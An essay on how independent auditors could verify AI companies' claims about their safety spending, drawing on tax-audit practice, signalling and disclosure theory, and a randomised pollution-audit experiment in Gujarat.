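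The auditor and the company should also agree on which records to keep. The IRS began offering such agreements to large and mid-size companies claiming the research tax credit in 2004. If a company keeps the agreed records, the IRS generally won't reject its claim for lack of evidence, though it can still decide that the work wasn't research. An AI company might have to start recording more information, such as the purpose of each large computing job.

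After the year ends, the auditor matches the company's total to its audited accounts. Suppose the company's total is $10 billion but the accounts show $10.9 billion of research expense, and the company explains that the extra $900 million is staff share awards, which its budget leaves out. The auditor would check the explanation, then confirm that the safety figure also leaves out share awards for safety staff. If the company had recorded its $250 million of misuse safeguards as a cost of serving customers, the safety figure would include that money but the $10 billion total would not. Adding it to the total would reduce safety's share from 8% to 7.8%.

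Tax inspectors have used audited accounts in much the same way. The IRS's *Guidance for Allowance of the Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2020), which the agency now labels as historical, let large companies start from the research expense in their audited accounts and make specified adjustments. Companies had to keep lists of the ledger accounts, departments and employees behind the number, and an authorised person had to certify the calculation under penalty of perjury. An AI company could ask its finance chief to sign a similar certification for its safety spending, which would give at least one person a strong reason to check the figure.

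This step is harder for the public to follow when a company is private. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time and so exempt from the regular reporting to investors required of listed companies. An auditor can still see a private company's accounts, but the public report should print the total because readers can't look it up.

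### Sampling projects and people

The auditor next tests whether work labelled as safety meets the criteria. Projects are a better unit than departments, because a department can do several kinds of work. The US contract standards also use the project as the basic unit for a contractor's own research, although contractors may group small projects.

Suppose the company reports 400 safety projects costing $800 million. The auditor examines the 20 largest, which cost $500 million, and finds that all qualify as safety spending. The other 380 cost $300 million, and the auditor examines 60 of them at random. Six are ordinary product work labelled as misuse safeguards. If the 380 projects cost similar amounts, about 10% of the $300 million, or $30 million, is probably mislabelled.

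With a sample of 60, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 20%, or $12 million to $60 million. Suppose the auditor had decided in advance that an error above $40 million would matter to readers. The estimate is below that limit, but the top of the range is above it, so the auditor can't stop there. The company might review all 380 projects and remove $30 million of mislabelled work, which would lower the safety share from 8% to 7.7%. The auditor would then test the company's review.

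A fairly serious labelling problem changed the result by 0.3 percentage points, while the choice of definition could change it by more than 20. An audit that checked every project but let the company choose the definition would miss the larger possible source of error.

The auditor should also sample projects that the company didn't label as safety. Some will contain safety work that nobody counted, which could make the figure too low. A company has less reason to undercount than to exaggerate, but an auditor who checks only for exaggeration won't produce a neutral figure.

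Staff time needs similar tests. The IRS tells its examiners not to rely solely on job titles or descriptions, because the research tax credit depends on what employees did. Examiners can check payroll records, performance reviews and calendars, and interview people. At an AI company, code changes and project messages might be better evidence than calendars.

When an employee does several jobs, tax law lets the company count all of that person's wages if at least 80% of the work qualifies, and otherwise only the actual share. This saves record-keeping, but it only rounds up. If 100 engineers each spent 80% of their time on safety, the company would report 100 full-time safety engineers when the work amounted to 80. A safety audit that used this rule could balance it by counting as zero anyone who spent less than 20% of their time on safety.

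The boundary also has to exclude work that supports safety research only distantly. The tax credit covers the work of a first-line supervisor of research or a machinist who makes a part for an experiment. It generally excludes managers further up, and it excludes the janitor who cleans the laboratory. Without a boundary like this, an AI company could count part of what it spends on its chief executive, lawyers and canteen as safety spending.

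### What computing records can prove

Auditors need to test compute separately, because the ledger may show only what the company paid for its chips, not who used them. On large clusters, a program called a scheduler decides which jobs run on which chips. Its logs typically record who submitted each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and ended. They often include a project label too.

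The auditor first checks that the logs are complete. Suppose the company has 20,000 chips, which could supply 14.4 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. The logs record 12.1 million chip-hours of jobs, 0.7 million lost to repairs and 1.6 million idle, which add up to the full 14.4 million. Safety jobs used 1.2 million chip-hours, or 8.3% of capacity.

This result would be wrong if the company had left out a cluster. For example, counting another 5,000 chips used only for commercial training would raise the total to 18 million chip-hours and lower the safety share to 6.7%, even if every safety job in the original logs were genuine.

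The auditor therefore needs evidence of how many chips the company has. Cloud bills are useful because they come from another company, the cloud provider, which the auditor can ask to confirm them. For chips the company owns, the auditor could use purchase records, a physical count and electricity use. These sources help establish the total, but usually won't show which jobs were for safety.

Chip-hours also need weighting, because an hour on an old chip may do much less work than an hour on a new one. The US contract standards require a similar adjustment when a company divides building costs by floor area, since a square foot of office doesn't cost the same as a square foot of warehouse. If safety researchers used chips half as fast as everyone else's, their 1.2 million hours would be worth 0.6 million hours on the faster chips, and their share would fall from 8.3% to about 4.3%.

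To test the labels, the auditor would select some safety jobs and trace each one to an approved project, the code it ran and the results it produced. Good records can show that a particular account ran a particular program on 500 chips for two days, but not why. A job called "robustness test" may check whether a model resists attack, produce data for the next commercial version, or do both. The logs also can't show whether the job was useful. If a researcher reserves 1,000 chips over a weekend and doesn't use them, the logs may still record 48,000 chip-hours of safety research.

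Someone could also alter the logs, so the auditor would have more confidence in copies that the scheduler sends automatically to a system the safety and finance teams can't edit. Collecting these copies throughout the year would be better than requesting them all in January.

Job names and code can reveal commercial secrets, so companies will be reluctant to hand them over. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest developing AI tools to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share. Using an AI developer's own model to audit that developer would create a conflict of interest.

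### Idle and low-priority compute

Some jobs have guaranteed use of their chips, while the scheduler can stop low-priority jobs whenever someone else needs the capacity. Suppose that of the 1.2 million chip-hours of safety work, only 0.4 million were guaranteed. The company could report that safety received 8.3% of its compute, but safety researchers could count on only 2.8%.

Low-priority compute costs the company little, because the chips would otherwise be idle. Researchers can still do good work with it, so auditors shouldn't ignore it. But a team that relies on it can't plan an experiment that needs 2,000 chips for two weeks, and will probably get the least compute when the company is rushing to finish a new model, which may be when safety work is most urgent.

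A safety team may not use all the computing time the company reserves for it. If the company reserves 1 million chip-hours and the team uses 400,000, reporting 1 million as research would be misleading. Leaving out the full amount reserved would also be unfair, particularly if the team had too few people to use it. The report should list the compute promised, the guaranteed compute used, and the low-priority compute used as separate numbers.

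### Relabelling between years

A company's safety share can rise because it does more safety work or because it classifies more of its work as safety. The simplest way to tell which is to recalculate last year's figure under this year's rules.

Suppose the invented company left security out of its definition last year and reported a safety share of 5%. This year it includes security and reports 7.7%, after correcting the mislabelled projects. The reported share has risen by more than half, but only because the definition changed. Last year the company also spent $290 million of its $10 billion budget on security, so under this year's definition last year's share was 7.9%, slightly higher than this year's.

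American tax law requires this kind of comparison for the research credit, which rewards increases in spending. A company has to include the same types of expense in the earlier years as in the claim year. The IRS describes a company, Research, Inc., that counted some special projects in the later year but couldn't say what similar projects had cost earlier because it had destroyed the records. A court disallowed the credit. An AI company that plans to report a trend should therefore keep its old logs and project files, even for work it didn't count as safety at the time.

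A company can also relabel work as safety without changing the definition. It might rename a product reliability team the "model robustness" team while the team keeps doing the same work. The auditor could list every project counted as safety work this year but not last year, and compare each project's plans, staff and results across the two years. This would also help check claims about staff, such as Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety projects, because a real transfer should change their daily work as well as their team's name.

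The date when a job was labeled as safety research is also useful evidence. An engineer who applies the label when starting the job probably isn't thinking about the annual report, but a manager who adds it the following January, while preparing that report, probably is.

### Interviews and unresolved errors

Auditors need interviews to fill gaps that records leave. The IRS uses interviews to confirm or challenge documents, and strongly recommends that a colleague join the interviewer to take notes and ask any questions the interviewer misses. An auditor of safety spending should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. Kahn's sources at OpenAI feared losing their jobs or shares, and people with that fear are unlikely to complain about missing compute in front of an executive.

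The auditor should speak to safety researchers whose requests for compute were refused as well as those whose requests were granted. Engineers on joint projects could explain what they would have done differently if safety hadn't mattered. If nobody can name anything, the company probably shouldn't count much of that project's cost as safety spending.

At the end of the audit, the auditor asks the company to correct the errors and explains any that remain. The company should be able to point out factual mistakes in the draft report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but not to negotiate the conclusion. If the company refuses access to a cluster or has deleted its logs, the report has to disclose that, because readers might otherwise assume that the auditor checked everything.

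### When safety is part of everyone's job

A company may object that safety is part of every team's work and that separating it would be artificial. This is partly true. An engineer who makes a model more reliable may not know how much of that work was for safety. The OECD acknowledges a similar difficulty in large defence and aerospace projects, where the organisations that fund or do the work often can't separate research from other spending.

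If nobody can separate safety spending from other spending, as the objection holds, the company also has no basis for claiming a precise figure such as 20%. It can say that safety is everyone's job, but then it shouldn't attach a percentage.

A company that wants to publish a number can report a range under published definitions. The lower end would count only dedicated safety work, and the upper end would add all the joint work. For the invented company, the corrected range is 7.7% to 22.7%. The width of the range shows how much of the claim depends on work that the company would partly have done anyway.

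Both ends of the range should be published every year. If the lower end fell from 7.7% to 4% while the upper end rose to 30%, the company might have moved specialists into product teams, where they could be more useful, or it might have cut its safety research and relabelled product work as safety. The range wouldn't show which had happened, but the auditor and the public would know what to ask about.

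Measuring safety spending could do some harm. To raise the lower end of its reported range, a company might move safety engineers from product teams to a separate department, where they would be easier to count but have less influence on what the company releases. Reporting the upper end as well reduces this pressure, though probably not completely, since journalists and critics may quote only the lower end.

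### A one-page public report

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Most people won't read a long document, so the public version could fit on a page. A report on the invented company might look like this.

| Item | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company devoted 7.7% of its $10 billion research budget to dedicated safety work this year. |
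| What counts | Alignment and interpretability research, dangerous-capability tests, misuse safeguards and security. The company wrote the criteria and published them before the year began. |
| Range | 2.5% for alignment, interpretability and capability tests alone; 7.7% for all dedicated work; 10.7% with the additional cost of safety in post-training; 22.7% with all post-training. |
| Compute | Safety jobs used 2.8% of available chip-hours with guaranteed access and 5.6% at low priority. Idle chips are not counted as safety compute. |
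| Change since last year | Last year's published share was 5%. Under this year's criteria it would have been 7.9%. |
| Errors | Six of 60 smaller projects we sampled were not safety work. The company reviewed the rest and removed $30 million from its figure. |
| Limits | The company had deleted two months of logs for a cluster that supplies 4% of its compute. |
| Conclusion | Except for the missing logs, in our opinion the figures above are fairly stated, in all material respects, under the published criteria. This is reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. |
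| Independence | The company chose us and paid our fee, which the full report discloses. We do no other work for it. |
| Not covered | We did not assess whether this spending made any model safer. |

The full report would describe the tests and samples in enough detail for an expert to judge them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish summarised or redacted versions while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full version. The auditor should write the public page, or at least approve its wording, because a company's communications team would have a reason to publish only the 22.7% and omit the rest of the row. For the same reason, the contract could require the company to quote both ends of the range whenever it mentions the audit in public.

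## Theory: when an auditor's report should change a reader's mind

A reader of a one-page report like that still has to decide how much the auditor's conclusion should change their mind. Since the 1970s economists have built models of such decisions, in which one party knows a fact, another doesn't, and a go-between may be able to check it. The models assume that people reason carefully about each other's motives, which real readers often don't do, so they are a better guide to how much readers should believe a report than to how much they will.

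### Why a company's own claim counts for little

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs the same, usually nothing, whether or not it is true. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains why readers may learn nothing from such a message. Suppose careful companies spend 12% on safety and careless ones spend far less, but both want the public to believe they spend 12%. If announcing the figure were enough to convince people, careless companies would announce it too. The announcement would then not show which companies were careful, so sensible readers would keep the opinion they had before.

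Cheap talk conveys more information when the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who wants the reader's estimate to be somewhat too high, but not as high as possible. The sender reveals only which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

For example, suppose readers think a company's safety share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. The company wants them to overestimate it by two points, perhaps because its investors would object to a much higher figure. It can then credibly tell readers only whether the share is below or above 6%. Readers guess 3% if they hear "below" and 13% if they hear "above". A company at exactly 6% wants them to guess 8%, which is equally far from both guesses, so companies on either side of 6% have no reason to lie. Readers would learn no more from an announcement of "12.4%" than from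 "above 6%". If the company wanted an overestimate of five points or more, readers would learn nothing from its announcement.

Readers can learn little from an AI company's unsupported claims about safety if the company wants to look as safe as possible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and provable disclosure as two ends of a range, with penalized lying in between. The threat of investors' lawsuits moves a listed company away from cheap talk, but not far when its claims are as vague as OpenAI's 20% pledge.

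The wish to keep a reputation for accuracy might also keep companies honest, since there are only a few leading AI developers and they make public claims all the time. But a company can lose that reputation only if people find out that it exaggerated, and outsiders may never learn how much of its spending really goes to safety.

### When commissioning an audit is a signal

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a costly action can convince people who wouldn't believe a mere claim. His main example was education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

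Meeting the education requirement, *y\**, raises any worker's pay by 1. It costs less productive workers *y\**, so they won't bother if *y\** is above 1. It costs more productive workers half as much, so they will bother if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if the education teaches them nothing.

A similar condition applies to audits. Call a company careful if its claim about safety spending is true and careless if it is false. Commissioning a strict audit separates the two if

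C₁ < B < C₂

where B is what a company gains when readers believe its claim, C₁ is what seeking a clean opinion costs a careful company, and C₂ is what it costs a careless one. If C₂ is less than B, careless companies commission audits too. If C₁ is more than B, nobody does.

Most of this difference has to come from the risk of failing the audit, because both companies can pay the auditor's fee. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, being believed is worth $50 million to a company, and a published failure does $20 million of damage. The table shows each company's expected gain from commissioning the audit.

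| Company and auditor | Chance of a clean opinion | Gain if failures are public | Gain if failures stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 95% | $44.5 million | $45.5 million |
| Careless company, lenient auditor | 70% | $27 million | $33 million |
| Careless company, strict auditor | 10% | –$15 million | $3 million |

The audit deters the careless company only when the auditor is strict and the public learns about failures. C₂ is then $65 million, which is the fee plus a 90% chance of both missing out on public belief worth $50 million and suffering $20 million of damage. If the company can keep a bad report private, C₂ falls to $47 million, which is less than B, so a careless company will take the risk even with a strict auditor. The terms on which a company may withhold the report therefore matter as much as the auditor's skill.

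Spence's model also limits how much education is worth requiring. Raising the requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 makes the better workers spend more on education without giving the employer any new information. Unlike education in Spence's model, an audit's tests produce evidence themselves, so a stricter audit can still be worth having. But a very expensive audit might drive away careful companies, especially small ones. A $2 million fee is trivial for OpenAI but could be a serious expense for a start-up. If only large companies can afford audits, having one may be better evidence of a company's size than of its honesty.

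In Spence's job market model, employers see how well people work after hiring them and correct any mistaken beliefs about education. The public gets no such feedback on safety spending, so readers who wrongly assume that only careful companies commission audits may never find out that they are wrong.

### Finding a false claim and reporting it

The pass rates in the table depend on the auditor. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. For safety spending, the breach would be a material error in the company's figure.

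Under this definition, an auditor's chance of exposing a false claim is its chance of finding the claim times its chance of reporting what it finds. Suppose one auditor finds 90% of false claims but reports only a third of those because it is afraid of losing the client. Another finds only 30% but reports them all. Both expose 30% of false claims. A reader who sees only their clean opinions can't tell them apart, but the first needs more independence, while the second needs better engineers or more access to the company's records.

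A high-quality audit requires the auditor both to find false claims and to report them. An auditor that finds 95% of false claims and reports 95% of those exposes about 90%. Skill and access mostly determine what an auditor finds, while payment arrangements probably have more effect on what it reports. Researchers tested the effect of payment arrangements on reporting in a field experiment in Gujarat, India.

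DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients has more to lose by covering up for one of them, because the others could leave if the truth came out. But a firm that specialised in AI and audited four developers might get a quarter of its income from each, so it would have a strong reason to keep them all happy. A large accounting firm would depend less on any single developer, but it might know less about computing clusters.

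Because the definition refers to the market's assessment, it describes an auditor's credibility. For a new kind of audit with no track record, credibility can differ a lot from the auditor's real chance of exposing a false claim.

### How far a clean opinion should raise belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The probability that a claim is true after a clean opinion is

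P(true | clean) = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 – p) × f)

where p is the probability the reader gave the claim beforehand, t is the chance that a true claim gets a clean opinion, and f is the chance that a false one does. In DeAngelo's terms, f is 1 minus the quality of the audit.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's claim is true, and that a true claim gets a clean opinion 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true, and 285 of those would pass the audit. A lenient auditor who passes 70% of false claims would also pass 490 of the other 700. Only 285 of the 775 clean opinions would then be correct, so a clean opinion should raise the reader's belief from 30% to about 37%. A strict auditor who passes 10% of false claims would pass only 70 of them. In that case, 285 of the 355 clean opinions would be correct, and the reader's belief should rise to about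 80%.

Readers who start from different opinions should end up in different places.

| Belief before the audit | After a clean opinion from the lenient auditor | After a clean opinion from the strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 33% |
| 30% | 37% | 80% |
| 70% | 76% | 96% |

Someone who deeply distrusts AI companies could take the strict auditor's report entirely seriously and still reasonably think the claim is probably false. That reader may need more evidence, such as a second audit by a different firm.

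Bad news is informative even when the auditor is lenient. If the lenient auditor refuses a clean opinion, the reader who started with 30% confidence in the claim should drop to about 7%, because true claims rarely fail the audit. Auditors who almost never criticise clients can therefore still do some good, but only when they object.

Readers usually don't know how often the auditor passes false claims. If our reader thinks the auditor is equally likely to be strict or lenient, the average chance that a false claim passes is 40%, and a clean opinion should raise belief only to about 50%. Learning that the auditor is strict would add 30 points. An auditor that wants readers to believe its clean opinions might publish how often it has refused to give one, or let someone else plant errors in a test set of records and publish how many it caught.

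The formula also applies only to the claim as the criteria define it. Suppose the reader is 80% sure that the company's figure is correct under its own criteria, but sees only a 50% chance that those criteria match what the reader means by safety. If a different definition would give a lower figure, the chance that the company spent 12% on what this reader cares about is about 40%, and even a perfect auditor could raise it only to 50%.

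### Trying several auditors

A company that can choose its auditor may be able to keep trying auditors until one approves its figure. Accountants call this opinion shopping. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of passing a false claim. The chance that three independent auditors all reject it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A company that tries all three and publishes the most favorable result therefore gets a false claim through about 66% of the time.

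With a single auditor, a clean opinion should raise the reader's belief from 30% to 58%. If the reader knows that the company could have tried three auditors, belief should rise only to about 39%. A reader who doesn't know about the other two will trust the report too much, even if the auditor who signed it was careful and honest.

Real auditors aren't fully independent of each other. If they all accept the same misleading project labels, a company gains less from trying several. But the company may not need to pay for three full audits. It could ask each firm in advance how it would treat joint post-training, then hire the most generous one. Changing the definition, as in the earlier budget example, could be easier still, because the company wouldn't need a new auditor.

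Shopping for a favorable audit works because readers can't see the earlier attempts. If a company had to announce its auditor and criteria before the year began, and publicly explain why any auditor left, readers could count those attempts. Requiring the company only to publish its final report wouldn't help, because that would keep them hidden.

### What to infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a company with an unflattering figure may not benefit from withholding it. Asseyer and Weksler, who study quality certification, also credit W. Kip Viscusi, who made the argument in 1978.

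Suppose five companies have safety shares of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. They can't publish a false figure, because an auditor would catch it, but they can stay silent. If all five did, readers would guess the average, 6%, for each of them. The companies with 8% and 10% would do better by publishing. Once they had, readers would know that the silent ones average 4%, so the company with 6% would publish too. The average of the two still silent would be 3%, so the company with 4% would follow, in a process economists call unravelling. Only the company with 2% would have nothing to gain by publishing, and readers would know its share because it was the only one still silent.

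The argument fails if publishing is expensive. Suppose an audit is worth its cost to a company only if it raises readers' estimate of the company's safety spending by more than 2.5 percentage points. The companies with 8% and 10% still publish, but the company with 6% doesn't, because it would gain only two points over the silent average of 4%. The silent group then includes a fairly respectable company as well as two poor ones. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) points out that sellers may do too much or too little testing and reporting when these are costly.

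Readers also may not know whether a company has a figure to hide, a problem Ronald Dye identified in 1985. If the example included five more companies that had never calculated their safety share, but whose true shares also averaged 6%, the companies with 2% and 4% could stay silent and readers couldn't tell them apart from those five. The seven silent companies would average about 5.1%, so the company with 6% would still publish, but readers would estimate the worst company's share at more than twice its true value.

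This excuse is plausible for AI companies for now, because without an agreed definition of safety spending, some may not have calculated a figure. A regulator could require every large developer to calculate its safety share and keep the records, without requiring it to publish the figure. Readers would then know that a company that published nothing had a figure and had chosen to withhold it.

Sobel notes that unravelling also requires the sender and receiver (here, the company and its audiences) to rank quality in the same way. The public might welcome a high safety share while investors see it as reducing profits, so a company with a high figure might withhold it too.

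No AI developer has published such an audit, but this should count only slightly against any one company, because the conditions for unravelling probably don't hold. If unravelling worked perfectly, readers would have to conclude that every developer was at the bottom of the range. Silence should count for more once a few competitors have published under similar criteria, because the cost and the lack of a definition will then be weaker excuses.

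Outside information won't necessarily lead a company to disclose more. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several informed parties who can each choose what to reveal. Under some conditions, when disclosure is costly, one party discloses less because others disclose more, and better outside information can leave the reader worse off. For instance, a rough outside count of safety staff could give a company an excuse not to pay for a proper audit.

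### Why a certifier may reveal little

So far we have assumed that the auditor publishes whatever it finds. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that a certifier able to choose the form of its report may prefer to reveal very little. In a class of markets with only one certifier, the certifier makes the most money by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

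The example of the five companies helps explain why. Suppose the certifier awards a badge to any company that spends at least 2% on safety. All five qualify, so readers who see the badge guess that the company spends 6%. They assume that a company without one spends only 2%, like the worst of the five, so each company will pay up to what it gains from readers guessing 6% instead of 2%. The certifier sells five badges, and readers learn almost nothing. If it published exact figures instead, the company that spends 2% wouldn't pay to have its figure printed.

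Real certifiers do something similar. According to *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on certification, those that sell pass/fail labels to companies, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the expected energy use and cost. A "safety spending verified" badge on an AI company's website would be like the Energy Star label. A report that gave the range, the joint-cost rule and the errors would be more like the EnergyGuide label, and a company might publish it only if the law required it or customers demanded it.

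Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because a good company can go to a rival certifier that will publish the company's exact quality. But competition also makes opinion shopping possible. Which effect is stronger depends on what the auditors compete over. Lizzeri's certifiers investigate and choose how much to reveal, so they can win clients by revealing more. In the shopping example, the auditors compete for clients who want a clean opinion. A standard report format and public records of who hired whom would make that kind of competition harder.

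Even a vague certificate may raise quality. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models a seller that chooses how good its product is. A certifier gives buyers better information, so the seller has more reason to provide quality, though it still provides less than it would if buyers were fully informed. A published audit might similarly lead a company to spend more on safety, provided the audit counted the right things.

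### Comfort instead of knowledge

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is sceptical of audits for a different reason. In *The Audit Society* (1999), he argues that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver, and that auditing often has harmful side effects on the organisations being audited. In a 1994 chapter with the same title, he described how auditors and regulators can both benefit from these inflated expectations. Auditors charge for the assurance the public imagines it is getting, which makes people less anxious whether or not the audit finds anything out. Regulators can point to the audit as proof that they are supervising the organisation.

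Power also argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's system for monitoring itself instead of the organisation's work. An AI company could satisfy such an audit by requiring staff to fill in an approval form for each safety project. The auditor would confirm that every project had a form, and a minister might cite the result, even though nobody had checked whether the projects had anything to do with safety.

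Bayes' rule is one way to measure the comfort Power describes. Suppose readers think an auditor passes 10% of false claims when it really passes 70%. A clean opinion then raises their belief in a claim from 30% to 80% when it should raise it only to 37%, so 43 points of the increase are unwarranted. A famous accounting firm's name could make this worse if readers assume the firm's skill at checking accounts extends to checking chips.

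Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, objects that Power never defines an audit, which lets him treat very different activities as if they had the same faults. She also finds his evidence thin, and cites a study of public management in eight countries which found that the role of audit had declined. Some audits do turn up unwelcome facts. In 1997 an Ernst & Young audit that Nike had paid for revealed lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam. Charities and trade unions regularly demand social and environmental audits, and companies regularly resist them, which suggests that audits don't always make companies look good.

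Maltby's best point is that Power leaves out the people who would benefit from better audits. When an auditor misses the signs that a company is failing, its employees and creditors lose money they might have saved if the auditor had done the job properly. They need auditing to improve, and giving up on it would leave them worse off. Power's position seems to have softened. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) concluded that accounting and auditing don't inherently undermine value and may enhance it.

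Maltby argues persuasively that audits are not always rituals. The Nike case shows that a paid auditor can report bad news, although one example can't establish how often this happens. Her reply is weaker on whether the public can tell a good audit from an empty one. She mentions that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after failing to detect the fraud at the energy company Enron, but people learned about that failure because Enron collapsed first. A company that overstates its safety spending might never suffer a comparable collapse, and if one of its models did cause a disaster, this wouldn't prove that the spending figure was false. Power's criticism therefore applies more strongly to safety spending than to ordinary accounts, unless someone regularly rechecks the auditors' work.

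### Is the spending itself a good signal?

Safety spending has an advantage over talk because it costs money. Sobel explains that even "burning money", or spending it on something useless, can be informative if it is a smaller sacrifice for better companies.

Suppose a company spends $800 million on dedicated safety work. A careful company might value the resulting safety at $600 million, so its net cost is $200 million. A careless company values it at only $100 million, so its net cost is $700 million. If looking careful is worth $400 million, the careful company spends the money and the careless one doesn't. This satisfies the same condition as before, since $400 million is between the two net costs.

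If a careless company can relabel $800 million of product work as safety for $5 million in paperwork, it will do so, and readers can no longer tell it from a careful one. Reported safety spending is a useful signal only when an auditor with strict criteria makes this relabelling harder.

Some genuine safety work is also weak evidence of a company's priorities, because it pays for itself and a careless company would do much of it anyway. Funding work the company can't sell, such as interpretability research, is stronger evidence. The lower end of the range from the earlier example therefore reveals more about priorities than the upper end, which includes all the joint post-training. The lower end isn't necessarily better evidence of safety, because the training might prevent more harm than the research.

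A company's wealth also makes the signal harder to interpret. A company with $100 billion in cash can spend $800 million to improve its image more easily than one with $2 billion. Comparing budget shares instead of dollar amounts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a company with plenty of cash may not mind wasting 5% of its budget.

The most serious objection may be waste. Autor (2016), in lecture notes on Spence's model, points out that people can profit from sending a signal that has no social value, or that does harm once its cost is counted. Suppose two rival AI companies each spend an extra $200 million on safety research that they chose mainly because an auditor will count it. Neither then looks more careful than the other, and the public is safer only if the research works.

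## Field experiments and archival studies: who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor

The earlier examples used hypothetical strict and lenient auditors. Researchers have compared real auditors' reports with independent evidence, and examined whether the results depend on who hires the auditor and whether anyone rechecks the work. They studied polluting plants, clothing and toy factories, company accounts, bonds and charities, so the findings apply only partly to AI companies.

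### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Farmers there sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

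The scheme barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

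*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. The sample was the 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions that were required to have these audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter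 earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that were still under the old rules, without warning those plants' auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two groups, treating the recheck results as correct.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
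| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The last two rows follow from the others if auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, which is roughly but probably not exactly right. The pass rates of 65% and 14% are close to the 70% and 10% of false claims that the lenient and strict auditors passed in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

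Auditors under the old rules also reported suspiciously similar numbers. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, they put 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Rechecks found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit, so the clustering wasn't simply the result of plants aiming for that range to save money on cleaning equipment. Readers could look for a similar pattern in safety spending. If several companies promised a 10% safety share and their auditors kept reporting 10.2%, someone should recheck the figures.

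Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre behind the experiment. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70%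 when it was more than ten times. No regulator punishes an AI company for a low safety share, so a more accurate audit might not have the same effect on its behaviour.

### What the experiment doesn't separate

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked the work all at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work without the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no rechecks could keep the extra money. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one, even if the fee came from a central pool.

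Two comparisons provide some evidence about the separate parts, but it is weaker than the main result because neither comparison was randomised. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, although actual pollution seemed to be falling. Audit firms that had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

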